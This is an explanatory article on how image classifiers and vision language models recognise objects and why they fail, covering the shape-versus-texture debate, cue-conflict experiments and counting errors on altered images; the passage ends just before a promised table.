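# Object recognition failures in neural networks and what they reveal about the representations vision models learn

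## How image classifiers work and what is meant by shape and texture

An image classifier is a computer program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a fixed list of categories. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network entered the ImageNet competition, an annual contest in naming photographs, and almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). By 2018 the winning network left the right category out of its top five guesses on fewer than 3% of photographs. People miss about 5.1% on the same task, according to Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

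Networks with scores like these can still label a leopard-print sofa as a big cat. People rarely make that mistake, since a sofa has the same form whatever covers it. Such errors raise the question of what the networks have learned to respond to, and in particular whether they recognise objects by their form at all. Answering it requires some understanding of how a network gets from a photograph to a label. It also requires care with the words "shape" and "texture", which researchers use in more than one sense.

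### The photographs

Most of the networks in this debate learned from ImageNet. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the collection held over 3 million labelled images when it appeared in 2009, while typical collections held tens of thousands. By 2014 it had grown to 14 million images in 21,841 categories. The ImageNet competition used only 1,000 of those categories, and in research papers "ImageNet" usually means this smaller set, which has about 1.3 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

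*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the challenge's dataset by gathering candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and having people check them by hand. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things. About 40% of the categories are animals and half are manufactured objects.

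### One photograph through a convolutional network

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. A photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog with a thick coat, enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

The first layer has 64 filters, each a small template of 147 weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours. The network lays a filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. It then rescales the sum and replaces any negative result with zero. The result is the activity of one unit, which is high when the patch resembles the template's pattern, such as a dark-to-light edge slanting to the left. The filter moves over by two pixels and the network repeats the calculation with the same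 weights, until the filter has covered the whole image. This operation, called convolution, produces a feature map, a grid of 112 by 112 numbers that records where in the photograph the pattern occurs. The network reuses the weights because a pattern useful in one part of a photograph is probably useful elsewhere in it.

The network then applies pooling, which keeps only the largest activity in each small neighbourhood of a map. This shrinks the grid to 56 by 56 and makes the result tolerant of small shifts, so moving the dog's whiskers by a pixel changes little. The next stage is 16 blocks of three convolutions each. A filter in these blocks sums over all the maps of the layer below, so a unit can respond to a combination of patterns, such as two edges meeting in a point. Each block also adds its input to its output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks easier to train. By the last block,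 the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 and the number of maps has grown to 2,048.

As the grid shrinks, each unit comes to depend on more of the photograph. The region that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for a simple chain of $L$ layers as

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

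where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions by which the filter moves in layer $i$. In ResNet-50 the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first layer and 11 after pooling, and every 3-by-3 filter in the next stage adds 8 more. At the last convolution it reaches 483 pixels, over twice the width of the photograph. The corresponding figures for AlexNet and VGG-16, two older networks that come up often in this literature, are 195 and 212.

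These widths are upper limits, and a unit may depend on a much smaller area. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why by counting the routes from each pixel to the unit. With one row of pixels and ten layers of filters, each two pixels wide with equal weights and stride one, the receptive field is 11 pixels wide. A pixel at its edge has one route to the unit, while the middle pixel has 252 and therefore 252 times the influence. As layers are added, the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. Training and strides above one both widen the curve, but a unit whose receptive field covers the whole Samoyed could still depend mainly on a patch of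 fur at the shoulder.

To reach an answer, ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 maps over the 49 positions of the final grid. The last layer then computes 1,000 weighted sums of these averages, one score per category. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If there were only three categories, with scores of 5 for Samoyed, 3 for Pomeranian and 1 for white wolf, the probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Softmax exaggerates the differences between scores. It also makes the probabilities add up to 1 for any picture, so the network cannot output "none of these", and a probability near 100% means only that one score is much higher than the other 999.

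The weights start out random. He and colleagues trained their network on 256 photographs at a time. After each batch, the training program calculated whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifted the weight a little in the direction that would lower the error. It did this up to 600,000 times, or about 120 passes through the collection. The error depends only on the scores and the labels, so nothing in the procedure favours the dog's shape over its fur.

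### The same photograph through a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images almost unchanged. Their network, which has no stack of convolutions, cuts a 224-by-224 photograph into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses one learned matrix to convert each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). It adds a position embedding, another learned vector, to each patch's vector to mark which of the 196 places the patch came from. It also starts the sequence with an extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no patch.

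An attention layer then compares each vector with every vector in the sequence, converts the match scores into weights with softmax, and adds to the vector a weighted mix of the contents of all the vectors. The smallest published version runs 12 of these comparisons in parallel in each layer. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the whole cycle runs 12 times in that version. The category scores come only from the final state of the class token, which can take in information from every patch in each cycle.

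A convolutional network's architecture makes it combine neighbouring pixels first, whereas a transformer's imposes almost no such order. Its first layer can combine the patch showing the Samoyed's ear with the patch showing its tail. But its position embeddings start out with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn this in training. A transformer therefore has easy access to the layout of the whole object, though it may not learn to use it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained their strongest models on as many as 303 million images, so when a transformer and a convolutional network behave differently, the cause may be the training data rather than the architecture.

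### Texture, local shape and global shape

A *cue* is a property of the pictured object that could be used to recognise it, such as its colour or outline. A *feature* is a property of the network, namely something in the image that a unit or combination of units responds to. White fur, for example, is a cue whether or not any network has a feature for it. This usage follows Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

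The Samoyed offers at least three kinds of cue. Its coat is a *texture*, which Geirhos and colleagues define as an image region with spatially stationary statistics. This means that any two patches of the coat have about the same mix of brightness, contrast and stroke direction. The pointed tip of an ear is *local shape*, the form of a short stretch of contour or of a single part. *Global shape* is the overall form, including the proportions of the parts and their arrangement, with the head in front of the trunk, four legs below and the tail curled over the back. It also includes contours inside the silhouette, such as the line of the muzzle against the chest.

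One can change either kind of shape while largely keeping the other. Replacing every curve of the dog's outline with short straight lines removes the local shape but keeps the arrangement, and people still recognise a dog. Cutting up the image and putting the legs where the ears were changes the arrangement while leaving most of the local shape intact.

The border between texture and local shape is less clear. A picture filled with hundreds of bottles side by side has the same statistics throughout, so it is a texture by the definition above, although each bottle in it still has a neck and shoulders. A network that labels this picture "bottle" may be responding to the shape of a single bottle. Results reported as evidence of reliance on texture are therefore sometimes just as compatible with reliance on local shape, and it is often safer to contrast global shape with all local features.

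### Two accounts of what the networks learn

Until 2019 or so, most descriptions of convolutional networks presented them as combining simple features into whole objects. In the standard version, given by LeCun and colleagues, the first layer detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, later layers combine these into parts of familiar objects, and the last layers detect objects as combinations of parts. Kriegeskorte (2015), reviewing the same networks for vision scientists, wrote that they acquire complex knowledge about the shapes associated with each category. Geirhos and colleagues call this view the *shape hypothesis*.

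Kriegeskorte was more cautious than the later debate might suggest. He used "shape" to mean features of any complexity that are defined by differences in brightness or colour, a definition broad enough to include much of the texture of fur. He also warned that published pictures of what single units respond to tend to show units that are easy to interpret, which may not be typical.

The rival account, the *texture hypothesis*, holds that object textures matter more than global shapes in these networks' answers. It grew out of scattered findings that small, local pieces of a photograph carry enough evidence to identify the category. The two accounts differ over something quite specific in the arithmetic. Since ResNet-50 averages its last grid and then takes a weighted sum, the score for category $c$ is, apart from a constant,

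$$s_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} w_c \cdot h_p$$

where $h_p$ stands for the 2,048 activities at position $p$ of the grid and $w_c$ for the weights of the category. The Samoyed score is an average of 49 contributions, one from each position, and the averaging discards where each came from. If the shape hypothesis is right, some units must already respond to the arrangement of head, trunk and legs before the average is taken, and their receptive fields are nominally large enough for that. On the texture hypothesis each contribution could rest on a small patch of coat, and 49 patches of white fur would add up to a Samoyed with no dog-shaped arrangement anywhere.

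The texture hypothesis has a weaker and a stronger form, which are easy to confuse. The weaker form is that local evidence would be enough to label most of ImageNet, and the stronger is that a given network relies on such evidence. The stronger form doesn't follow from the weaker, which is a claim about the photographs and not about the network.

### Why errors are informative, and the latency problem

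Accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture, because in those photographs both cues point to the same category. A Samoyed has both the coat and the build of a Samoyed, so a network that responded only to the coat would label it correctly, as would one that responded only to the build. With a leopard-print sofa, the cues point to different categories, so the network's label gives some indication of which cue carried more weight.

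A network may register an object's shape even when its label doesn't reflect it. Suppose that the shape of a leopard-print sofa raises the score for "studio couch" to 4, the print raises the score for "leopard" to 6, and all other scores are negligible. Softmax then gives "leopard" 88% and "studio couch" 12%, so the label is "leopard" although the shape raised the probability of "studio couch". A network can also contain units that respond to shape but have almost no weight in its last layer, in which case even the probabilities would show no trace of the shape.

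Showing that texture or colour can decide a network's answer does not show that the network lacks shape information. That information may be latent, overshadowed by cues that predicted the labels better during training. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem. They also criticise earlier work that credited networks with using shape, because it did not separate local shape from global shape. A network may recognise a hammer by the curve of its claw without any information about where the claw sits on the handle.

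They also distinguish three questions: whether a trained network uses shape to classify images, whether different training could make it do so, and which kinds of shape its computations could extract from an image at all. A mislabelled sofa is direct evidence about the first question but provides very little evidence about the other two.

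## Single pictures that networks get strangely wrong

A picture that a network mislabels in some bizarre way is much like a medical case report, which describes one patient whose illness took an odd course. It proves that such an error can happen and may suggest an explanation for others to test, but it doesn't show how common the error is and rarely settles the cause. An added difficulty is that a different network may label the same picture correctly.

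### The leopard-print sofa

The best-known case comes from a blog post, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015), which begins with a photograph of a leopard. A convolutional network had labelled it correctly, with jaguar and cheetah as much less probable alternatives. This impressed Khurshudov, who couldn't tell the three animals apart, so he looked up how they differ. The jaguar is the heaviest, with dark eyes and a large jaw. The leopard is smaller, with yellow eyes and smaller paws. The cheetah has a long, slim body and two black lines running down from its eyes.

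The cats are much easier to tell apart by their coats. A jaguar has large rosettes with a small black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has only plain black spots. A patch of fur from almost anywhere on the body is therefore enough to identify the animal. Khurshudov began to suspect that the network used only the coat, treating the photographs as shapeless pieces of texture, and had learned nothing about jaws or paws. To test this, he needed a picture with a spotted pattern but no cat, so he chose a photograph of a sofa in a spotted print.

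He gave the picture of the sofa to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and it returned category 290, "jaguar". He also reported failures by the commercial services Clarifai and ImageIdentify, and by Microsoft's and Google's services, although he admitted he had "cheated a bit" by turning the sofa on its side for ImageIdentify.

Khurshudov offered two explanations, which lead to different predictions but can't be told apart from a single picture. The first is that the training data is to blame. Spotted sofas are rare, so black spots in the training photographs are a nearly perfect sign of a big cat, and they are even more useful when the network has to separate several kinds of big cat. If this explanation is sufficient, the network did what its training rewarded, and adding enough spotted sofas to the training set would fix the error. The second is that the architecture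 is to blame. A leopard's outline changes completely with its pose, from a full silhouette with four paws to a back and a curled tail, but the spots are visible in every pose. A network built from small local filters can therefore handle all the poses by detecting spotted patches across the image and ignoring how they are arranged. In that case more data wouldn't help much. Khurshudov ended on this second view, arguing that there would always be another object in an unexpected pattern.

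The post did not surprise people who worked with such networks. When anglerfish (2015) submitted it to Hacker News, a programmers' forum, one practitioner replied that convolutional networks are "very good single glance texture recognizers" and that a person who saw the photograph for a split second might also report a leopard. Another reader disagreed, arguing that people are extremely quick to spot anything with a face and legs. The practitioner thought the training data was the more likely cause, and suggested training on leopard-patterned objects from many categories. A different reply attributed the mistake to the architecture, saying that pooling discards much of the information about where features are and that the network cannot take a second look to check for a head, legs and a tail.

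One commenter questioned whether the answer was much of an error. The photograph could show a sofa patterned like a leopard or a leopard shaped like a sofa, and ruling out the second takes knowledge of the world that the network had not been given. On this view, a classifier that gives some probability to both "leopard" and "sofa" is working correctly. The objection is hard to dismiss because Khurshudov reported only the top category, so "studio couch, day bed" could have ranked anywhere below first.

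Other readers tried the photograph on other systems. ImageIdentify labelled it a small sofa when it was upright, and someone who had worked on the system explained that its developers had not trained it to handle large rotations. An online demonstration built with the same software as CaffeNet labelled it "studio couch, day bed" with a probability of 97%. Within weeks of the post, systems of the same general kind had identified the sofa correctly, so using convolutions does not make the error inevitable. Surface pattern may still outweigh form in some networks, but testing that hypothesis properly required images made for the purpose, such as a cat with elephant skin.

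### Evolved images and drawings of cats

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) created images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, but that a trained network assigned to a category with a probability of over 99%. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random images, keeps those that the network rates most probable for some category, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the selection and copying many times. The patterns often contained features of the category. Those for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and those for "remote control" had a grid of buttons.

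Many of the images repeated the same element. When the researchers deleted some of the copies, the network's probability for the category often fell, though usually only a little. This would be expected if a network adds up local evidence from all over the image, as the averaging step in ResNet-50 allows. But a probability of 99% means less than it seems to, because softmax has no option for "none of these". The images also came from a long search for one network's weaknesses, and although many misled a second network, some did not. Like the tiny adversarial changes that can flip a photograph's label without visibly altering it, they show which images can mislead a network but provide little information about how it handles photographs not designed to mislead it.

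In 2016 a vision researcher tested networks on contours with hardly any texture by making several sketches of a cat from a photograph. ImageNet has no general category for cats, so any of its five domestic kinds counted as correct. VGG-16 labelled the roughest sketch "fire screen", though the researcher's two-year-old daughter recognised it at once. It labelled the most careful sketch "Egyptian cat", but with a probability of only 5%, about the same as for zebra and triceratops. ResNet-50 gave that sketch a 74% probability of being "dalmatian" and 4% of being "Egyptian cat". The researcher then cut a photograph of a cat into pieces and moved them apart, and ResNet-50 still labelled it "tabby", with a probability of 91%.

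The researcher's conclusion that these networks rely only on texture goes too far. A pencil sketch lacks colour, shading and background as well as fur, and the networks had trained almost entirely on photographs, so they may have failed because drawings were unfamiliar. The answer "Dalmatian" does hint that the network was responding to black marks on white. The result for the cut-up photograph suggests that the overall arrangement of the cat mattered little for this one picture, but the pieces could still contain whole eyes and ears, so the network could have relied on local shape just as well as on fur.

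### Which textures lead to which labels

Khurshudov found his example by guessing which texture might mislead a network. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, looked for such associations without choosing them in advance. They took the Describable Textures Dataset, 5,640 images sorted into 47 kinds of texture such as bubbly, scaly and polka-dotted, and gave all of them to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The strength of the association between a texture $t$ and an object category $c$ is the share of the images of that texture that the network put in that category:

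$$E_{t,c} = \frac{N_{t,c}}{N_t}$$

Each texture has about 120 images, so a single image changes the result by just under one percentage point. They repeated the exercise with ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family.

| Texture | Top two labels from ResNet-50 | Top label from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb 73.1%, chain mail 7.1% | honeycomb 75.3% |
| Striped | zebra 38.1%, tiger 16.9% | zebra 42.6% |
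| Dotted | bib 24.8%, shower curtain 14.8% | bib 41.5% |
| Polka-dotted | bib 24.7%, Windsor tie 12.5% | bib 34.0% |
| Scaly | honeycomb 13.5%, tile roof 7.1% | honeycomb 9.4% |
| Bumpy | custard apple 7.3%, jackfruit 4.9% | custard apple 10.2% |

Hoak and McDaniel sort the associations into three classes. Some are strong and expected, like the one between honeycombed textures and honeycombs. Others are strong but unexpected. Dots, for example, lead to "bib", and Hoak and McDaniel found several polka-dot bibs in ImageNet's training photographs. The third class consists of expected associations that are missing. Images of scales did not lead to any fish or reptile, perhaps because the scales in the training photographs varied too little for the network to learn a general pattern, or because it had learned to recognise those animals by shape or colour. If the second explanation is right, the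 same network may rely on texture for some categories but not for others.

The table is a good source of hypotheses, but it only records what the network outputs when an image contains little except texture. The network has no category for dots, so it has to give dotted images some other label, and "bib" may just be the least bad option. This doesn't show that the network needs dots to recognise a bib. The explanation from the training photographs is plausible, but Hoak and McDaniel browsed them without counting, and they did not train a network on plain bibs to see whether the association disappears. The honeycomb result is weaker because some of the images of honeycombed texture show real honeycombs, for which the label is correct.

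Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, extended the idea to photographs of objects. They used ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had mislabelled them. ResNet-50 labels one group of these photographs "honeycomb", although the objects have nothing to do with honeycombs or with each other. Their surface patterns, however, look much alike. These cases resemble the leopard-print sofa, but nobody had to look for them one at a time, and they make it quite believable that texture causes errors outside specially chosen examples.

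Hoak and colleagues go further, and report that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A contain a texture that is not the dominant one for the object's true category. To arrive at this they had to determine which texture each photograph contains, and they did so with the network itself. They first ran synthetic images of 56 textures through it and calculated a row of association scores $A_i$ for each texture $i$, with one score per object category. A photograph $x$ then gets the texture whose row is most similar to the network's probabilities $p(x)$ for that photograph:

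$$\text{texture}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x)\cdot A_i}{\lVert p(x)\rVert\,\lVert A_i\rVert}$$

Every term on the right-hand side of the formula comes from the network's outputs. If the network labels a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb" with high confidence, the formula will tend to assign the photograph the honeycombed texture, whether or not it contains any hexagons, and count that texture as misaligned with "lizard". So the 90% is largely another way of saying that the network got these photographs wrong.

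Hoak and colleagues compared the formula with human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and picked the best-matching texture from four options, one of which was the formula's choice. They agreed with the formula over 90% of the time when its choice was "hairy" or "fluffy", but only 13% of the time when it was "cobwebbed", below the 25% expected from guessing. The photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, so this check doesn't show how well the formula works on the misleading ones in ImageNet-A. Because ImageNet-A consists of errors by design, no analysis of it can show how often texture misleads networks in general.

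### Animals with an extra leg

The networks discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems are vision language models, which combine an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into vectors) with a language model that answers questions about the picture in words. Such a model doesn't have to choose between "leopard" and "sofa", but it can still make strange errors about familiar things. Researchers have collected enough of these errors to measure how often they occur.

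Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered well-known objects and asked models to count. For the animal test, they had an image generator draw 91 animals from the side and add one leg to each, giving 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They checked by eye that the extra leg was clearly visible. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?". Other tests used an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, flags with one star too many or too few, and game boards with an added or missing row.

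Five leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of task and 2.12% on the animals. Of the wrong answers about animals, 94% were the normal number of legs, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the errors. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

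Newer models score higher, but their scores vary widely. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports scores on this test of 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, updated at the end of April 2026, listed 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for Seed2.0 Lite. ByteDance doesn't explain how it averaged the tasks, so these figures may not be fully comparable with the 17% from 2025. Even so, one model's mistake on an example is a poor guide to how another model will answer.

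Similar tests show that the problem persists and depends heavily on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images and 15.1% on altered ones, yet it scored 85.1% on altered images from industry. In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues made 554 pairs of images that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. With reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones. Humans scored 97.5% on the altered images, but that score is based on the majority answer of 25 people per image, which is probably more accurate than a typical individual's. Models gave the usual number far more often when a part was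 missing than when there was an extra one. Switching reasoning on in four of the models raised their average on altered images by only 3.8 points.

With the five-legged puma, as with the leopard-print sofa, an association from training overrides something plainly visible. But CaffeNet misidentified the object, while these models identify the puma and then misreport how many legs it has. The fault could lie in the image encoder or in the language model that receives its output. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of image encoders and found that it could determine the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Those encoders must belong to other models, since outsiders can't read the internal activity of the five commercial ones, but the result suggests that a model can answer wrongly even when its encoder registers the extra leg.

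The evidence on what triggers the usual answer is mixed. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name into the picture, accuracy dropped by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that what the language model associates with the name plays a part. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the question with general words, such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Recognising the animal by sight therefore seems to contribute to the error, but the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between the models' scores on normal and altered images.

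## Tests that give an object the wrong texture

Different networks gave the leopard-print sofa different labels, so that picture could not show how often texture overrides shape. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and showed them to both people and networks. One picture shows a cat with an elephant's wrinkled skin. ResNet-50 had labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71% probability. It labelled the altered picture "Indian elephant" with 64% probability, and the next most probable labels were indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan.

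### The cue-conflict experiment

The pictures cover 16 categories, of which five are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant) and eleven are manufactured objects, such as bottles, clocks and trucks. For each category, Geirhos and colleagues gathered ten photographs of an object on a white background and three pictures of a texture. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Manufactured objects seldom have a distinctive surface, so their textures were generally pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. The four networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, had all been trained on ImageNet. A source picture stayed in the set only if all four labelled it correctly.

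The first tests removed texture instead of replacing it. People did much better than the networks on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on thin outlines. But a network trained on photographs may fail on such pictures just because they are unfamiliar, as with the pencil sketches of a cat. A fairer test needed pictures with the colour, shading and fine detail of photographs.

Style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the manner of another, can produce them. It adjusts the pixels of an image a little at a time, with two goals. One is for the image to produce nearly the same activities in a trained network as the photograph of the cat does, position by position, which preserves the cat's layout. The other is for it to have nearly the same Gram matrix as the picture of elephant skin. The entries of this matrix are

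$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_{ip}F_{jp}$$

where $F_{ip}$ is the activity of feature map $i$ at position $p$. An entry is large if two features tend to be active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, shuffling the positions would leave the matrix unchanged. This fits the definition of texture as content with the same statistics everywhere, but it also means that the features of a network, and not human judgement, determine what counts as texture.

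The 1,280 images pair every shape category with every texture category five times. In 80 of them, the shape and texture come from the same category, so only 1,200 are true *cue-conflict images*.

Nine experiments involved 97 people, but only ten of them saw the conflict images with neutral instructions, which stated that there was no right or wrong answer. These ten looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then at the image for another 300, according to the main text. (The appendix gives 200, which fits its total of 2.2 seconds per trial.) A noise pattern followed for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing of the image, since the networks compute their answers in a single pass. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Geirhos and colleagues converted the networks' ImageNet categories into the same 16, so that a label such as "tabby cat" counted as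 "cat".

Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape in 95.9% of cases, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Only ten people took part, but their individual scores varied little, from 92% to 99%, according to *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023). The result was not specific to ImageNet, since a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection, favoured texture in much the same way.

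### What the score leaves out

These percentages are values of the *shape bias*. If $N_s$ answers name the shape category and $N_t$ name the texture category, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that name neither the shape nor the texture, and there can be many of them. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of 22.3% for a ResNet-50, with 67.33% of its answers naming either cue. For 1,200 images, that works out to 628 answers that named the texture (52%), 180 that named the shape (15%) and 392 that named neither (33%). Random guessing among 16 categories would have named the shape about 75 times, so the shape had a small influence on the answers.

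Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. The first names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%, while the second names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first names neither cue on 90% of images.

Real models can mislead in a similar way. The table below converts some of the scores that Gavrikov and colleagues reported into answers per 100 images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. CLIP is a *language-aligned model*, meaning it was trained to match images with their captions. Its image encoder can be a transformer or a convolutional network. InternVL-Chat 1.1 is a vision language model.

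| Model | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 20.8% | 15 | 57 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| CLIP with a transformer encoder, after further training on ImageNet | 32.1% | 27 | 56 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.4% | 29 | 35 | 36 |
| CLIP with a transformer encoder | 59.8% | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 61 | 28 | 11 |

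ViT-B/16 scores 13 points higher than the CLIP model that was trained further on ImageNet, mostly because ViT-B/16 classified images by texture much less often. The two models classified images by shape almost equally often.

The score also depends on which labels are allowed. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified an average of 4% of conflict images by shape and 21% by texture when the top label could be any of the full 1,000. Restricting the labels to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Shape's share of the combined total, a rough stand-in for shape bias, therefore rose from 16% to 40% with no change to the networks or the images.

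### Scores of later models

Vision transformers usually have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 named the shape almost twice as often as ResNet-50, so its higher shape bias does not come only from giving fewer texture answers. But it was also trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs, which may explain part of the difference. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports a higher shape bias for transformers than for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, but the gap almost disappears when both are trained with CLIP.

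Captions may help explain CLIP's high scores, since a caption usually names an object and seldom describes its surface. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language guidance to ordinary training shifted answers from texture to shape on a small conflict set. The evidence conflicts on whether captions are sufficient. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scores no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports a clear shape bias in CLIP models with convolutional encoders.

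Further training of CLIP's transformer encoder to classify ImageNet photographs reduced its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, CLIP keeps its shape bias if the further training on ImageNet uses its original task of matching images with text. This suggests that the classification task, more than the photographs, shifts the model's answers towards texture. Model size does not account for the scores. An earlier version of the same study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), gives 54% for a large CLIP model and 63% for a smaller one trained on the same data.

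Small differences between papers' results deserve little weight. Jaini and colleagues got 80% for CLIP when they described each category with one phrase, and 57% when they combined 80 phrases. Gavrikov and colleagues tried the same kinds of wording and got about 60% every time.

The highest scores come from image generators, which Jaini and colleagues turned into classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images with the help of a text description. To classify a dog with the texture of a clock, one adds noise to the picture and has the model reconstruct it 16 times, once from the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", once from the same prompt with "clock", and so on. The answer is the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original picture:

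$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with an amount $t$ of random noise $\epsilon$, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction from the prompt for category $y$, and $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts. Imagen reached a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93%, and Parti, a generator of a different design, 92%. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison, a transformer with 22 billion weights, reached 87%.

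Jaini and colleagues found evidence that diffusion models' high shape bias comes at least partly from training on noisy images, rather than from having to know an object's form in order to draw it. Noise removes fine detail first, and most texture is fine detail. When they trained an ordinary ResNet-50, which does not generate images, on noisy photographs and also added noise during the test, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Its accuracy over 17 sets of distorted or otherwise unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. A high shape bias can therefore come from losing texture as well as from recognizing shape better. Noise probably doesn't explain everything, since Parti, which is not a diffusion model, also has a shape bias above 90%.

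Vision language models can also take instructions about which cue to name. Gavrikov and colleagues asked such models which of 16 categories best described each image. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%, but GPT-4V's was 48%. They then asked for the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" instead, and also had a language model search for more effective wordings. Across these prompts, InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. Changing the image had a much larger effect. Heavy noise raised the same model's score to 91.7%, and shuffling the image in small patches lowered it to 6.1%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

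### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that this unfairly favours texture, because convolutional networks add up local evidence from all positions. ResNet-50, for example, averages its final features over 49 positions. Nearly all of them can contribute evidence for "elephant", but the cat's outline crosses only some.

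Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested this in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* by editing the original conflict images and giving them to an unchanged ResNet-50. They painted the background white, put the object in front of a landscape, or shrank it on a white background. The table gives the scores, again converted to answers per 100 images.

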